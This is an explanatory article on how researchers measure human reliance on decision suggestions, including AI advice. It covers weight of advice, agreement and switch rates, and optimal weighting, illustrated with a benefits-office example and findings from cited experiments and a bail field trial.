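# Measuring appropriate and excessive reliance on decision suggestions

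## What does it mean to rely on a suggestion?

Researchers in psychology, management and human–computer interaction study how people rely on suggestions when making a final decision. The suggestion may be a recommended decision, a number or a draft text, and it may come from a colleague, a statistical tool or a language model. Researchers want to know how much the suggestion influences the decision, and whether that influence is too great or too small. Managers tend to worry more narrowly about rubber-stamping, in which staff who are supposed to review suggestions approve them without properly examining them.

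A caseworker in a benefits office sees a claim for housing support on screen with the suggested decision "refuse", and signs the refusal. The office now has a record of a suggestion, a matching decision and a signature, which could have come about in at least three ways. The caseworker may have read the file, seen that the claimant's income was over the limit, and decided to refuse without help from the suggestion. They may have been leaning towards granting the claim, noticed the suggestion, looked at the income again and changed their mind. Or they may have signed without opening the file.

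If the suggestion is right, all three caseworkers send the claimant the same letter. If it is wrong, the caseworker who works cases out independently has a fair chance of catching the mistake, and the one who doesn't open files has none. For the caseworker who changed their mind, the chance depends on how well they reviewed the case the second time.

One could ask people which of these they did. A questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offered four options: the participant ignored the AI, did the task first and then compared answers, looked at the AI's suggestion first and then verified it, or always took the suggestion. These options match the caseworker's possible histories well. But the answer is a self-report about a whole session, and few employees would admit to always taking the suggestion on a form that their manager will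 read.

People who agree with a suggestion can very often have reached the same answer before seeing it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge 24 skin lesions each as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI suggestion beside their answer. In 2,986 cases, both the suggestion and the doctor's final answer were correct. In 2,847 of those, or 95%, the doctor had been right before seeing the suggestion. Someone who saw only the final answers might have credited the AI with all 2,986 correct decisions, although it had changed at most 139 answers from wrong to right. These doctors were unusually reluctant to change their minds, so the proportion would be different elsewhere, and an office that keeps only final decisions can't calculate it.

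### Reliance and trust

A person relies on a suggestion when they let it determine or change their decision. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice (XAI means explainable AI). *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more broadly, for any adhering to or overriding of a recommendation. The caseworker who reached "refuse" alone relied on the suggestion in the broad sense but not the narrow one. The narrow sense is closer to what a manager means, but it is harder to observe because it depends on what caused the decision.

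The standard definition of trust comes from the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI". Trust is often confused with reliance. Scharowski and colleagues point to two 2019 experiments that both set out to study trust, but one team counted how often participants followed the machine and the other gave participants a survey. If one team finds an effect on "trust" and the other doesn't, their results may not conflict, because they measured different things.

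Trust surveys somewhat predict what people do. Among the dermatologists, self-reported trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's suggestion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.425 between a questionnaire score and following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants relied on an automated aid more as it became more reliable and less as it became less reliable, but the trust they reported did not change. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI systems, but still relied on them heavily. The evidence is mixed. *In human–machine trust,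 humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which stated trust and behaviour matched closely and others in which they did not.

Trust and reliance are only loosely linked because other things also drive reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues list time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence among them, and conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A caseworker with forty files due by Friday may think very little of the tool and still sign what it suggests. A trust survey is useful for learning what an agency's staff think of the tool, but it can't replace a record of what they decided. The agency also can't conclude that staff trust the tool just because they accept its suggestions.

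### First answer, suggestion, final answer

Long before AI tools reached offices, psychologists who study advice between humans separated agreement from influence using a method called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" gives a first answer alone, sees a suggestion from the "advisor", and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. A typical question is the year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a judge writes 1850, learns that another participant wrote 1880, and settles on 1860. The experimenter can see directly that the suggestion moved the judge's answer by ten years.

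This procedure is widely used. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from it, with 17,296 participants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI researchers then adopted the procedure, with the AI system as the advisor.

If the benefits office had used this procedure, its log would have three entries per case. They would be "refuse, refuse, refuse" for the caseworker who reached the answer alone and "grant, refuse, refuse" for the one who changed their mind, so the log would distinguish the two. The procedure is less useful for identifying the caseworker who never opens the file. They have to type something before the suggestion appears, so they type "grant" without reading and then switch, which leaves the same entries as if the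 suggestion had persuaded them. The procedure therefore shows that a suggestion changed an answer, but not whether the caseworker thought about the change.

Some formal work excludes rubber-stamping by assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make their own prediction about each case and considers it alongside the AI's recommendation. This makes it possible to calculate how well someone could do by combining the two as well as possible.

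These experiments also differ from office work such as working through a queue of claims. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, examined 143 studies of advice and found that 82% used laboratory experiments. Typically, students or other laypeople take suggestions from an anonymous stranger, decide within minutes, and stand to gain or lose a small payment. The field studies do involve professionals, but they are not much like working through claims either, because they mostly ask where managers sought advice on things like strategy, often by having them recall it afterwards.

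### When the suggestion is there from the start

The judge-advisor procedure is sequential, meaning that the suggestion appears only after the person has committed to an answer. In a concurrent procedure, the suggestion appears together with the case. These terms come from Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*; other researchers call the two workflows "human-first" and "AI-first". Many workplaces use the concurrent form because asking for a first answer takes time, but most research uses the sequential form. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a sequential procedure and four a concurrent one (some used both).

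In the concurrent form, the caseworker's signature is ambiguous again. Tejeda and colleagues point out that a match could mean the person took the AI's advice or reached the same judgment independently, and there is no first answer to show which.

One way to separate reliance from agreement is to measure how often people match a suggestion they haven't seen. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) found that clinicians who saw an AI's treatment recommendation chose the same treatment about 42% of the time, but clinicians who hadn't seen it made the same choice 33% of the time, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the AI.

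Tejeda and colleagues turned the same idea into a statistical model. Their participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, in alternating blocks with and without AI suggestions. The researchers used the unaided blocks to estimate how likely each person was to get each image right alone, then worked out how often people must have switched to the suggestion to give the answers they did in the aided blocks. Suppose people would pick the correct answer 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time when the AI suggests it. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, they must have switched in half of the remaining 30% of cases. A separate sequential experiment, where the switches were visible, gave a similar picture of when people follow the AI. The method needs a supply of decisions made without the suggestion, which an office no longer produces once it uses the tool for every case.

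An agency could ask caseworkers for a first answer before showing them the suggestion, but this would change the behaviour it was trying to measure. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, participants who had to attempt a decision before getting help from generative AI made better final decisions than those who had the help from the start. According to *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), making people deliberate before they see a recommendation can reduce their acceptance of bad suggestions but may also make them reject more good ones. Schoeffer and colleagues raise a related concern, that people anchor on their own first guess and then won't change it. A figure from a sequential trial therefore describes how staff behave when they have to answer first, and they may behave differently in ordinary work, when the suggestion is already on the screen.

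### When reliance is appropriate

Judging whether following the suggestion was a good idea also requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the case. Both the suggestion and the decision can be checked against it. In the housing claim, the ground truth is the result of applying the rules correctly to the true facts. An experimenter knows it in advance, but a benefits office may learn it only months later, from an appeal, or may never learn it.

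Overreliance is following suggestions more than is warranted, and underreliance is rejecting them more than is warranted. Both definitions depend on what counts as warranted, which differs between measures. Under the usual working definition, reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct suggestions and rejects wrong ones. Accepting a wrong suggestion then counts as overreliance, and rejecting a correct one as underreliance.

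Under the working definition, if the claimant's income really was over the limit, "refuse" was correct and all the caseworkers relied appropriately. This is odd, because one of them never opened the file. Partly for this reason, some researchers require more than a good match between decisions and correct answers. Raees and Papangelis quote a 2023 definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A single decision can't show this ability, though a series of decisions might. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also objects that the working definition makes appropriate reliance depend on an outcome people could not know when they decided.

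Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. If the caseworker wrongly decided on "refuse" before seeing the same suggestion on the screen, about half the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review take an approach that would record this as overreliance, because the final decision matched a wrong suggestion. Most of the others would exclude the case because the suggestion changed nothing. They would count only cases where the person's first answer and the suggestion differed and one of them was right. This stricter count is closer to reliance in the narrow sense, but an office can produce it only if it collects first answers.

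The measures an agency can use therefore depend a good deal on what it records. Four families of measures are in common use or under serious discussion. Three suit decisions and numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the fourth, edit distance, for drafted text, which often has no single answer to agree with. All four require the suggestion and the final decision or text, and the table lists what else each requires.

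| Family of measures | What it captures | First answer? | Ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | How far a person's estimate moves towards a suggested number | Yes | No |
| Agreement and switch rates | How often decisions match the suggestion, and how often people change their answer to match it | For the switch rate only | No |
| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | How often a wrong suggestion becomes the final decision | Only to see whether the suggestion displaced a correct answer, which takes both kinds of data | Yes |
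| Edit distance | How much a person changes a drafted text | No | No; the draft and the final text are enough |

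## How far does a suggested number move a person's own estimate?

Some decisions are numbers, such as the amount of a weekly payment, and a person can follow a suggested number part of the way. Of the measures that Ibrahim and colleagues compare, only weight of advice can record this. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the suggestion that their final estimate covers:

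weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggestion − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, illustrate this weight with a first estimate of 150, a suggestion of 163 and a final estimate of 155. If these are pounds of weekly housing support, the suggestion was £13 above the caseworker's first estimate and the caseworker moved £5 towards it, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. The final estimate is therefore an average in which the suggestion counts for 38% and the caseworker's first estimate for 62%. The weight would be 0 if the caseworker stayed at £150 and 1 if they accepted £163.

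The formula leaves out the correct payment, so the 0.38 shows how much the suggestion influenced the caseworker, but not whether it should have.

### Weights on human and AI advice

When the advice comes from another person, people usually move less than halfway. Himmelstein and Budescu put the common range for the mean weight at 0.2 to 0.3. In a typical experiment, Yaniv (*Receiving Other People's Advice*, 2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and used another student's estimate of each date as the suggestion. The mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5, even though their advisers were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv attributes this to people being able to recall the reasons for their own estimate but not see the adviser's. Consistent with this, the more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall,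 gave the advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the other half.

Bailey and colleagues found a higher mean of 0.39 in their meta-analysis. Some of the difference comes from what experimenters told participants about the adviser. The mean was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Even the neutral figure is above 0.3, so the usual range is probably a bit low for the literature as a whole. But the true mean may be lower than 0.39, because the researchers found signs that studies that found small weights were missing from the published record.

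Studies of AI advice often find larger weights. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, gave 87 students in Osaka news articles written by people, by a machine, or partly by each, and asked what percentage of each article was human-written. Each student then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or a fellow student. The mean weight was 0.592 for GPT-4 and 0.326 for fellow students, although the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. In 2025 sessions, a new group gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.505, and another group gave linguists' estimates 0.551. Fu and Hanaki suggest that the weight on ChatGPT's estimates was lower than in the earlier sessions because beliefs about AI had changed. However, they had also moved a survey about those beliefs from after the task to before it, which could also have affected the weight.

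The way researchers average people's responses can affect the measured weight on a suggestion as much as the source of the advice does. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played city managers and forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme. Each suggestion was labelled as coming from a municipal AI system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting a single weight to everyone's answers gave 0.65 for the municipal AI and 0.55 for each of the others. Averaging each person's weights and then averaging across people gave 0.38 for the municipal AI, 0.41 for the outside assistant and 0.44 for the human expert, which moved the municipal AI from first to last. Much of the difference arises because fitting a single weight gives more influence to rounds where the suggestion was far from the first estimate. Neither ranking is good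 evidence of a difference between the sources, because the 95% confidence interval around the 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and each source came with different forecasting tasks.

Some studies vary the label on the advice to see whether people treat it differently when they are told it comes from an AI. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model. Whether the adviser was called an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert" made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports that the label changed how often people revised their answers, but that those who did revise behaved similarly under either label.

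I would not read these results as evidence of a general preference for machines.

Perceived expertise explains much of the pattern. In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, information about the adviser's quality was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice. The Osaka students treated ChatGPT much more like the linguists than like their peers.

### Problems with the formula

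If the caseworker's first estimate is £163 and the suggestion is also £163, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of their 2,610 observations (4%) for this reason. An office with experienced staff and an accurate tool could lose a far larger share of its cases, and the weight would then describe only those where the first estimate differed from the suggestion.

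Suggestions that are merely close to the first estimate cause a different problem, because small changes then produce large weights. If the caseworker starts at £150, sees £151, rechecks the rent and settles on £154, the weight is 4. If the recheck leads to £146 instead, the weight is −4. With a suggestion of £190, the same £4 changes would have given weights of 0.1 and −0.1. A few large weights can distort an average, so *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* left out rounds where the suggestion was less than five units from the first estimate when averaging people's weights.

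Values below 0 or above 1 are uncommon. In Yaniv's first experiment, over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. Researchers handle the rest in different ways. Many change negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Fu and Hanaki kept the negative ones, and *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* allows anything from −5 to 5. Bailey and colleagues point out that changing negative values to 0 biases the average upwards. If one caseworker moves halfway towards a suggestion and another moves equally far away from it, their average weight is 0, but changing the negative value to 0 raises it to 0.25. Small differences between studies may therefore come from how the researchers cleaned their data.

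The weight also depends on how far the suggestion is from the person's first estimate. In Yaniv's second experiment, knowledgeable students gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while less knowledgeable students showed no clear pattern. Yaniv used only three distances, which could not show what happens when advice is very close. To test this, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked students how far apart European capitals are and generated advice that differed from each first estimate by 5% to 75%. The weight rose steeply as the advice moved away from the first estimate, then slowly declined. It was low for the closest advice because students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time. Even where the weight declined, students changed their estimates by more kilometres as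 the advice got further away.

This makes it risky to compare weights across teams or over time. Suppose an agency improves its tool, and suggestions that used to be 20% away from caseworkers' estimates are now 5% away. The average weight could fall even if staff think as highly of the tool as before.

Advice can have an effect even when its weight is 0. Schultze and colleagues also asked students how confident they were before and after seeing the advice. Advice close to their own estimates raised their confidence the most, even though they mostly kept those estimates. A caseworker who estimates £150 and sees a suggestion of £152 may stay at £150, giving the suggestion a weight of 0, but skip a check they would otherwise have made.

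Advice can also influence the first estimate in later cases. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) report three experiments in which people's first estimates became more accurate after they received advice on earlier questions of the same kind, particularly when the advice was good. In the formula, that improvement counts as the person's own judgment. A year of advice from a tool may considerably influence a caseworker's "unaided" estimates.

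### Decline, adopt or compromise

A team's mean weight on suggestions is 0.5 if half its members ignore every suggestion and the other half copy every one, but also if everyone always moves their estimate halfway to the suggestion. A manager looking for rubber-stamping can't tell from the mean alone which team they have.

Real data often look like a mixture. Himmelstein and Budescu describe distributions with three peaks, at 0, at 1 and in between. In Yaniv's first experiment, the mean weight was 0.27, with 58% of individual weights at about 0.3 or lower and 22% at about 0.7 or higher.

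Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two steps. A person first chooses to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. Only those who compromise go on to the second step, where they settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The mean weight is then:

mean weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

Suppose people keep their own estimate in 50% of cases, adopt the suggested number in 10%, and compromise in the other 40%, giving the suggestion an average weight of 0.4. The mean weight across all cases is 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, which is in the usual range for human advice, even though people didn't change their estimate in half the cases.

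Separating the steps can change the interpretation of a result. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which people gave more weight to algorithms than to other people. The difference came from the first step, where both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright. Those who compromised did not give the algorithm's advice noticeably more weight. For an agency, more outright adoption is more worrying than heavier weighting, because Himmelstein and Budescu regard the first step as a low-effort choice and the second as one that takes work.

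Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the two-step model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice outright. Studies and individuals differed widely, however, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Office staff may adopt suggestions more often than these participants did, because they rarely have to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion.

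An agency that collects first estimates could report the three shares for each reviewer alongside the mean. The shares would show which reviewers adopt nearly every suggestion, even when the team's average is ordinary. Whether those reviewers are doing anything wrong depends partly on how good the suggestions are.

### What weight would be best?

Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight and say that people who give less discount advice too heavily. That standard is reasonable when the adviser is as accurate as the person, as in Yaniv's experiment with students advising students, but it is a poor one for a tool that is much more or much less accurate than the staff who use it.

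To find the best weight, start with the simplest case. Assume that the caseworker's errors and the tool's errors each average out to zero (they are unbiased) and that knowing one tells you nothing about the other (they are independent). Call the variance of the caseworker's errors H and the variance of the tool's errors A. If the caseworker gives the suggestion a weight of w, the variance of the final error is:

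(1 − w)²H + w²A

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)H + 2wA = 0

Solving for w gives:

best w = H / (H + A)

So the best weight on the advice is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation is £20 for the caseworker's errors and £10 for the tool's, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The table shows the effect of other weights.

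| Weight on the suggestion | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | £20.00 |
| 0.27 (the mean in Yaniv's first experiment) | £14.85 |
| 0.5 (meet halfway) | £11.18 |
| 0.8 (best) | £8.94 |
| 1 (copy it) | £10.00 |

In this example, a caseworker who always moves halfway to the tool's suggestion makes larger errors than a colleague who copies every suggestion without opening the file. Moving halfway, a weight of 0.5, is underreliance here, even though it seems like balanced judgment. Copying is slight overreliance and adds about £1 to the typical error compared with the best weight.

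Small departures from the best weight matter little. At 0.7 or 0.9, the standard deviation is still only £9.22. Yaniv found something similar in real answers. Using the true dates, he calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, while the students' actual weights averaged 0.27. The advice had already cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced their final errors by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

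Errors are often not independent. The caseworker and the tool may both read the same out-of-date payslip, or the tool's developers may have trained it on the office's past decisions. If C is the covariance of the two errors (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), the best weight becomes:

best w = (H − C) / (H + A − 2C)

With standard deviations of £20 and £10, a correlation of 0.25 between the errors raises the best weight on the suggestion from 0.8 to 0.875. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1, which means the caseworker can do no better with these two numbers than copy the suggestion. When the caseworker and the tool are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 for any correlation below 1, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias. If both estimates are £10 too high, every weighted average of them is also £10 too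 high.

In the Osaka results, the students' first estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and the advice from both GPT-4 and fellow students was off by about 28. Because the errors were so similar, these formulas give a best weight close to 0.5 for either source. The 0.592 that students gave GPT-4 was therefore only slightly too high, while the 0.326 they gave their peers was too low by a wider margin. Students relied on GPT-4 almost twice as much as on their peers mainly because they gave their peers' advice too little weight.

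To work out the best weight, an agency needs ground truth for a sample of cases so that it can estimate how large the two sets of errors are and how strongly they are correlated.

Even then, that weight is best only if the same weight must be used for every case. A caseworker who can tell which suggestions are unreliable should do better by varying it, perhaps accepting the tool's figure for a standard tenancy and ignoring it when the claimant's rent changed last week. People can do this to some extent. In Yaniv's third experiment, the advice pointed towards the true date half the time and away from it the other half. Knowledgeable students gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. Zhang's students, however, gave about the same weight to correct and incorrect advice from the GPT model.

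## What do agreement and switch rates record?

When a caseworker has to grant or refuse a claim, their decision either matches the suggestion or differs from it, whereas with a payment they could move part of the way towards the suggested amount. Researchers therefore count matches for decisions like this. The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the suggestion, and the override rate is the share that differ from it. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person moved to the suggestion, out of those where their first answer differed from it.

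Suppose a caseworker gives a first answer on ten housing claims, sees the suggestion for each one and then decides:

| Claim | First answer | Suggestion | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| 3 | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| 7 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
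| 8 | Grant | Refuse | Grant |
| 9 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 | Grant | Refuse | Grant |

The final decision matched the suggestion in every claim except 6, 8 and 10, so the agreement rate is 70% and the override rate is 30%. The first answer differed from the suggestion in claims 3, 6, 8 and 10. The caseworker switched to the suggestion only in claim 3, so the switch rate is 1/4, or 25%.

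If initial agreement is the share of first answers that match the suggestion, and nobody abandons a matching answer, then:

agreement rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

For the ten claims, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. The same agreement rate can result from very different amounts of switching. Suppose that in one office, first answers match the suggestion 80% of the time and staff switch to the suggestion in half of the remaining cases. In another, first answers match 50% of the time and staff switch in 80% of the remaining cases. Both offices have an agreement rate of 90%, but suggestions changed 10% of decisions in the first and 40% in the second.

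### Different denominators

Published switch rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) divides switches by initial disagreements, as above. Others describe the rate as a share of all decisions. Raees and Papangelis found switch rates in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed. Their main text describes the rate as the percentage of decisions that people change, but the formula in their appendix divides by initial disagreements.

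For the ten claims, the switch rate is 25% of initial disagreements but 10% of all decisions. The gap is wider when people and the tool usually agree. If first answers match the suggestion 95% of the time and staff switch to the suggestion whenever they don't match, the switch rate is 100% of initial disagreements but 5% of all decisions. A manager who read "5%" without checking the definition might conclude that staff hardly ever defer to the tool.

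The numerator of the switch rate can vary too. In some descriptions it includes any change of answer, and in others only changes to the suggested answer. The two counts can differ because people sometimes move away from a suggestion they had agreed with. When there are more than two options, as in the multiple-choice questions that He and colleagues used, they can also move to a third answer.

### What a first answer adds

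The switch rate leaves out cases where the person and the suggestion agreed from the start. He and colleagues note that these cases don't clearly signal reliance, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats reliance as undefined in them.

Leaving these cases out can make the remaining sample small. If a caseworker decides 100 claims and their first answer matches the suggestion in 86, only 14 claims remain. If they switch in seven of those, their switch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%, which is too wide to show whether they usually switch or usually keep their first answer.

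### What a first answer costs

Asking people for a first answer takes time, and it can also change their final answer. Some researchers ask for one to produce this effect. He and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested it as one of three ways to reduce overreliance. The other two were showing the AI's advice only on request and making people wait for it.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, compared people who answered before seeing a suggestion with people who saw it from the start. They recruited 531 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one short profiles of 40 offenders from Pennsylvania's courts. For each offender, participants estimated the probability of re-arrest within three years and made a yes-or-no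 prediction. They judged the first 14 cases without help. For the next 25, a statistical tool provided its own probability estimate. The researchers randomly assigned 260 participants to see this estimate together with the profile. The other 271 answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

Participants who answered first took an average of 14.9 minutes over the 40 offenders, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others, or about eight extra seconds for each of the 25 cases. The median judgment took 10 seconds, and a first answer on a real claim would take longer. But a caseworker who was going to read the file anyway would lose little more than the time it takes to enter an answer. First answers can also be useful later. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which studies how to combine independent human and AI judgments, reuses only the answer-first half of this experiment.

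The yes-or-no predictions showed no effect of answering first. The agreement rate was 65.4% in both groups, and accuracy was 57.6% for those who answered first and 57.4% for those who didn't. But participants who answered first ended with probability estimates closer to the tool's. They started an average of 18.8 percentage points away and ended 13.3 points away, while those who saw the tool's estimate immediately ended 16.1 points away. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people who see a number first often stay close to it. They suggest that people who have already given their own answer feel freer to accept the tool's, whereas people who see it immediately want to show that they aren't just copying. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

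The yes-or-no results may understate the tool's influence. Participants saw only a probability, which the researchers converted into a yes or no using 50% as the cutoff. But participants still predicted re-arrest about a quarter of the time when their own estimate was below 50%. Someone could therefore copy the tool's 45% exactly, answer "yes" and count as disagreeing with it. The participants who answered first did respond to the tool's probabilities, giving them an average weight of 0.37. An agency would have the same difficulty if its tool displayed a risk score instead of a recommended decision.

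In the answer-first group, the switch rate also depended heavily on how switching was defined. Participants changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers after seeing the tool's estimate, but only 68.3% of those changes were towards the tool. They therefore switched to the tool's side in about 7% of all decisions, or about 18% of those where they had initially disagreed with it. They switched in 49.8% of disagreements where the tool pointed to re-arrest and they had said no, but in only 14.8% where the tool pointed to no re-arrest and they had said yes. Participants' recollections were a poor substitute for these records, since they reported revising about a third of their yes-or-no answers.

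*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses the experiment and disputes the conclusion that the two groups performed alike. It compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who, in each case, chooses whichever prediction is more likely to be right, the person's own or the tool's. People can fall short of this ideal by following the tool too often or too rarely overall, or through poor discrimination, which means following it in the wrong cases. Participants who answered first lost less from following the tool at the wrong rate, but slightly more from poor discrimination. The reanalysis also found that the better of two simple policies, always following the tool or always ignoring it, would have scored slightly higher in the group that saw the tool at once than in the other group, so similar accuracy was a slightly worse result for the group that saw it at once.

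This suggests that asking for a first answer can bring the overall level of reliance closer to what is appropriate without helping people choose which suggestions to follow. I would treat this as only a hint, though, because the calculation needs an unaided prediction for every case. Participants who saw the tool immediately never gave one for those cases, so their result depends on what is substituted for the missing predictions.

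### Withholding suggestions at random

Instead of asking caseworkers for first answers, an agency can hide the suggestion on randomly chosen claims. The tool still logs a suggestion for every claim. Because the choice is random, the claims with hidden suggestions differ from the rest only by chance. Their agreement rate therefore estimates how often caseworkers would have matched the suggestion without seeing it.

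Suppose decisions match the suggestion 93% of the time when staff can see it and 86% when they can't. As in Tejeda and colleagues' comparison of blocks with and without AI suggestions, the gain of 7 percentage points means that the suggestion moved half of the 14% of decisions that would otherwise have differed:

share moved = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden)

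This estimates the switch rate without any first answers, provided that the suggestion led nobody to abandon a matching answer. If it led staff to do so in 2% of claims, it must have led them to switch to the suggested answer in 9% to leave a net gain of 7 points. The true switch rate would then be 9/14, or 64%.

In the answer-first group of the re-arrest experiment, the formula missed almost half of the switches. Agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% before participants saw its estimate to 65.4% afterwards. The formula turns those figures into a switch rate of about 10%, but the rate calculated from individual records was 18%. The two rates differ because participants also abandoned 5.2% of the answers that had originally matched the tool's. People may do this less often when they see a clear recommendation instead of a probability.

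Withholding suggestions at random leaves most work unchanged, unlike asking for an initial answer before showing the suggestion. But if the tool improves decisions, claimants whose cases are decided without it lose that benefit.

It also needs many cases. If an agency with 20,000 claims a year hid the suggestion in one claim in twenty, it would have about 1,000 claims without a suggestion after a year. The 95% confidence interval around the 7-point difference would run from roughly 5 to 9 points. With 4,000 claims a year, it would have 200 such claims, and the interval would run from roughly 2 to 12 points. A single caseworker might have only 25, far too few to judge caseworkers individually.

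Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a field trial with this design in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores and other information into a recommendation. The judge received the assessment in randomly selected cases.

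When the judge couldn't see the recommendation, 659 of 943 decisions (70%) matched it. When the judge could see it, 716 of 948 (76%) did. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the difference at 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% confidence interval about 2 to 10), so most of the agreement would have occurred even if the judge hadn't seen the recommendation. If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, showing it changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from it.

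The counts also show that monitoring the overall mix of decisions isn't enough. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, agreement rose from 85% to 89%. The first change increased the use of cash bail and the second reduced it, so the overall share of people given cash bail hardly changed, at 25% with hidden recommendations and 26% with visible ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) likewise found little overall effect on the judge's decisions in preliminary data from the same trial. A benefits office that tracked only its refusal rate could similarly miss a change in how staff use suggestions.

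### Was following the suggestion right?

The table of ten claims doesn't show which decisions were correct. The caseworker's switch in claim 3 corrected a mistake if the claimant was ineligible, but introduced one if the claimant was eligible. The agreement rate is 70% and the switch rate is 25% either way, because neither uses the ground truth. A high agreement rate might also just mean that staff and the tool are both usually right.

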